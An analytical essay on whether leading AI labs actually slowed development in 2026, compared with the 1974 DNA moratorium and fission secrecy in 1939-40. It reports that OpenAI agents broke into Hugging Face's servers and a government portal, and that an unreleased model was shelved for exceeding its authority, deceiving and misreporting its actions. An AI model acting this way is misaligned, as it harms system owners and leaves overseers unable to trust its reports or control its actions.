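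Americans have similar trouble reading China. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for safeguards. But Alibaba has announced that it intends to build superintelligence. An American official can cite either Xi's calls or Alibaba's announcement to support the policy he already favours.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

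Trump and Xi discussed AI three times during the year. They signed nothing after the first talks, in Beijing in May, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), written before the second talks.

When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House announced that both would call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. A White House fact sheet describes a hotline for reporting incidents, and Amodei welcomed the hotline.

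Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

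| Meeting | What came of it | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing signed | Guardrails for AI |
| Washington, September | A hotline for AI incidents | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | No explanation of how the military agreement would work | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account |

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The promise about military decisions would be hard to check even if the two governments spelled it out, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered an AI's advice or just approved it. The think tank IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would lay useful groundwork for an agreement on pace without requiring either government to slow down first.

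The hotline could be useful sooner. In July, Hugging Face knew of a break-in to its servers at least five days before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents also got into a non-public Australian government portal for health statistics. If agents from an American lab had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing might have spent those days deciding whether it was under attack. A prompt call could calm such a crisis. But a government that had ordered an attack would also claim it was an accident, so the caller would need to offer records that the other side could check.

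## Did anyone slow down after insiders called for it?

Scientists had called for restraint in their own fields long before the AI labs did, and on one occasion nearly everyone they addressed complied.

### Biologists put off their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other biologists feared that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

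In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter in the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to "join with the members of this committee in voluntarily deferring" two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

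About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced the moratorium with rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more securely a laboratory would have to contain it, in some cases by using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made the recommendations a condition of its grants in 1976. No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium in the seven months it lasted.

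Berg's group had advantages that the AI labs lack. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique and had as much to gain from using it as anyone. The pause they asked for was narrow and temporary, so biologists could carry on with most of their other work. The reward for getting ahead was scientific credit, which required publishing, so no one could benefit from breaking the pause without revealing it. An AI lab can train a forbidden model in secret and benefit by using it to build the next one.

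Restraint became harder once money was involved. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and one laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

### Physicists try to keep fission quiet

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had tried something harder in 1939. Physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, those neutrons could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, and somebody might build a bomb. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, and suggested keeping any such finding out of the journals so that Germany wouldn't learn of it.

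Joliot's group in Paris reported in March that fission does release neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing in New York and asked their journal to hold the papers back. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris to propose a general agreement to withhold such papers. Joliot's group replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already told the press about similar work. The New York papers then appeared, and on 22 April the French group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office that the first country to use nuclear explosives would have an unsurpassable advantage.

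Joliot's group did care about the danger. After war broke out, they sealed their account of how a reactor might work and left it with the French Academy of Sciences instead of publishing it. But in the spring of 1939 they had expected others to publish anyway, and one leaked story seemed to confirm this. They were in the same position as a cautious AI lab that races because it expects its rival to race.

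Secrecy worked better in 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee that could delay them. One result that stayed secret was Fermi's measurement of how well graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and got a misleading result, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians dispute how much withholding Fermi's measurement mattered.

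In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, concluded from this silence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Szilard had asked physicists to hide their results, which is the opposite of candour. He had not asked them to stop their research, so even complete success would not have slowed his own side.

### The pause that no lab took

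In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The organisers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. They said governments should impose a pause if the labs didn't act quickly.

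No leading lab paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he thought the letter lacked technical detail. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he registered his own AI company, which he unveiled in July.

The signatories included some of the field's best-known scientists, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Unlike Berg's signatories, who had been giving up their own experiments, most of them were asking other people to give up theirs. Labs could learn a lot from the letter about public concern, but almost nothing about whether their competitors would stop.

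### From June to September 2026

Three years later the proposal came from inside a leading lab. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who runs its research institute, wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. They wanted labs to be able to verify that rivals around the world had slowed down, because otherwise the least cautious developers could use the time to catch up.

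OpenAI had published a different view the day before, according to The Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

OpenAI's position had changed by September, after the Hugging Face attack and the employees' statement in July. A few days before Amodei's essay, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would work with other frontier labs with or without government support. He also said it would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes the main companies' positions that week.

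Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. According to Berkowitz, Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. Musk's endorsement was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown. Altman had told Fortune on Friday that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public that year.

Altman then explained that pacing meant progress would still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring take significant resources. On this definition, a lab paces itself whenever safety work takes time or computing power that could have gone into a better model. Every lab already does some of that, so a competitor could not tell from Altman's explanation what OpenAI would do differently.

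Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, so at least one large American developer was free to keep racing even if the other four stopped. Berkowitz also observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI of any kind): Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips.

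The accord fits on a page, plus the signatures, and asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
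- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

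The accord, which Amodei called "a start", doesn't limit the pace of AI development, but it does cover monitoring during training. That matters because the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released. However, the auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, so a competitor wouldn't necessarily learn what they found. The accord has so little to do with pace that Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his mind about a slowdown.

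The text had no deadlines either, until the companies met the government's AI task force in early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January it will have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

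On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the agreement set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, nor did Google or Meta.

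The table compares the September statements with the earlier calls for restraint.

| Call | Who spoke | What they asked for | Who could defect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Szilard and a few other physicists, in private | Keep results on neutrons out of journals | Any group with uranium and a neutron source | The French published, then everyone did |
| Fission, 1940 | Breit and journal editors | Let a committee delay papers | Authors who went around the journals | American journals withheld important results |
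| DNA, 1974 | Leaders of the field | Put off two kinds of experiment | Any equipped laboratory, but only by publishing | A moratorium of seven months |
| AI, 2023 | Mostly people outside the leading labs | Stop training stronger models for six months | Every leading lab | No lab paused |
| AI, September 2026 | The heads of four leading labs | A slower pace, with no figure or date | Those four labs, Meta and the Chinese labs | Outside evaluators and one delayed training run, while releases continued |

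Those who spoke in September 2026 had more power to act on their words than those who spoke in 2023. The four men could have delayed their own training runs that afternoon, as Berg's group gave up its experiments. But Berg's colleagues knew exactly which experiments to put off, whereas nobody could say after 12 September whether a particular training run would break the understanding between the labs.

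### What the labs released

The labs kept releasing models rapidly. These were their main decisions about new models between September and early December.

| When | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 28 September, when the news broke | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October |
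| October | Google | Introduced Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and a pause in the general release of new frontier models |

Sol and Luna came out less than two weeks after Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the day it signed the Paris Call. The next day Musk, who had written that Amodei was right, predicted that his forthcoming Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

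The most striking act of restraint was OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, where it would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model fell short of the company's standards. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in one evaluation of whether it kept to what it was authorised to do and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that OpenAI had expected a major improvement on a model it had released only that month.

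OpenAI's customers got GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks after the news. The decision was worth making because it kept a deceptive model off the market, but it barely interrupted OpenAI's releases. We can also infer little from it about the speed of research, which can continue whether or not a lab releases the model.

### What happened to capabilities

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra held the record in September with 169. Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 in November, and Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would have risen by a little over two points in those two months, rather than five.

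In the two months after the leaders of four labs endorsed a slower pace, the public frontier advanced about twice as fast as the trend. The record rises in jumps, so one step between two models is too little to show that progress sped up, but it is no evidence that progress slowed.

The index also lags behind labs' decisions. A lab spends months training, testing and preparing a model before selling it, so the models that appeared in the autumn mostly reflect decisions made before 12 September. Anthropic's postponed training run will affect what the company can release in 2027. Even then the effect may be hard to see, because six weeks of progress at the earlier rate adds only about 1.6 points, much less than the gap between the September and November records.

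### What the companies themselves called pacing

Anthropic linked several of its actions to the call for a slower pace. In his November essay, Amodei presented them as first steps towards following five principles he wants Congress to adopt: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The paragraph on the postponed training run, which StanislavKrym reproduced, is headed "Pacing the Frontier". In it, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are so close together.

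OpenAI drew the connection less directly, giving its own safety standards as the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Basu reported that Altman gave a similar reason for not going public, saying OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it was not giving up the money it needed to compete. On the day of the White House accord, it introduced products meant to let AI work for longer and more independently.

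OpenAI contributed most clearly to pacing AI development by making agreements with outside evaluators and publishing a loss curve as a possible basis for common limits. Neither step alone slows the company, but labs would need something like both to enforce an agreement on pacing.

### Did the statements cause the restraint?

The best evidence that anyone slowed down is the labs' agreements with evaluators. Amodei offered a specific arrangement on 12 September, Altman matched it that day, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed up evaluators by mid-November. OpenAI might have done this eventually, but it is hard to believe that it would have promised the same kind of access on the same day if Amodei hadn't written his essay. Everybody also agreed with his more general call for a slower pace, but that call contained no specific commitment for them to match.

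It is harder to say what caused Anthropic's delay, because the same man called for the slowdown and decided to delay. Perhaps he had already decided to slow down and then announced it in the essay. Or perhaps, having told the world that the industry must slow down, he would have been embarrassed to start the next run on schedule. In that case his candour made it a little harder for him to go ahead, though probably not enough to stop him if a rival had pulled far ahead.

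A common cause explains more of what OpenAI did. OpenAI had paused some work on Astra in August because of possible cybersecurity risks, weeks before the September statements. Altman gave his interview about going public the day before Amodei's essay appeared. GPT-6.1 Astra's failures, exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions, were similar to those that had embarrassed the company over the summer. OpenAI would have had strong reasons to shelve the model even if nobody had mentioned pacing.

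Amodei gave two reasons for calling for a slower pace, the same incident and how fast AI was helping to build its successors. So the incident probably caused some of the restraint directly and some indirectly, by making people speak out. Candour still played a part, because Amodei could not have written about the attack in such detail if OpenAI and METR had not published what they knew.

### Politics and the elections

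The September statements came just over seven weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November. Berkowitz reported that legislators suddenly saw political advantage in cracking down on AI, that some were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session so they could act, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. The companies may have preferred to design a slowdown themselves rather than leave it to Congress. David Sacks wrote that their appeal might turn out to be "an election-season psyop" if they didn't follow through.

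The timing suggests that the labs weren't only performing for voters. OpenAI and Google released new models in September and October, just before the election, when restraint would have looked best. Anthropic may have decided before the vote to delay training, but it announced the delay almost four weeks afterwards, too late to impress voters. The loss curves and OpenAI's agreements with evaluators also came after the vote.

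That counts against Sacks's suspicion, but it doesn't rule out a broader political motive. The new Congress would meet in January, and a company that wants to influence a law has reason to look responsible while legislators are drafting it. Amodei announced the delay and proposed legislation in the same essay, as Lotz (2026) reported that morning in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But a sincere company would also have wanted the law to bind its competitors, so we can't tell the motive from the timing.

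The White House clearly had some influence. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown in mid-September and signed the accord two weeks later, after Trump had brought everyone together. This kind of pressure gets signatures quickly, but Trump was asking for self-policing, so it did nothing to slow development.

### Was there much restraint to explain?

The sceptical answer best fits the public record of capabilities. After 12 September, seven new models were released or on their way to release, and the record score rose faster than usual. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay amounted to only two to three days. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence so that it can set an example as a leader, and that this encourages others to race as well as to copy its safety practices.

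The autumn's releases show that the statements had not produced an agreement. They don't show that the people who made the statements were lying, because cautious labs that don't yet trust each other would keep releasing models just as bold ones would.

Actions that a racing lab would rather avoid are stronger evidence of willingness to pace. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of a believed statement, OpenAI put the chance that Anthropic was willing to pace at 42% after the September essay. If a willing lab would be twice as likely as an unwilling one to postpone a training run and move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, the November announcement should raise that estimate to about 59%. With the payoffs used for the cautious labs, this would be well above the 39% OpenAI would need to pace. But OpenAI would also have to think that Anthropic trusted it in return,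 and OpenAI had not given Anthropic similar evidence by postponing a training run.

It is too early after three months to tell whether these steps will add up to a slowdown. Nobody can reconstruct what would have happened if Amodei had stayed silent, because there are only a handful of labs and they are all reacting to the same incidents, the same government and each other. Anthropic expects to begin its postponed run in January. If it waits longer because its security or alignment still falls short, or if a competitor postpones its own run in response, that will be better evidence of a slowdown than anything the labs did in the autumn.
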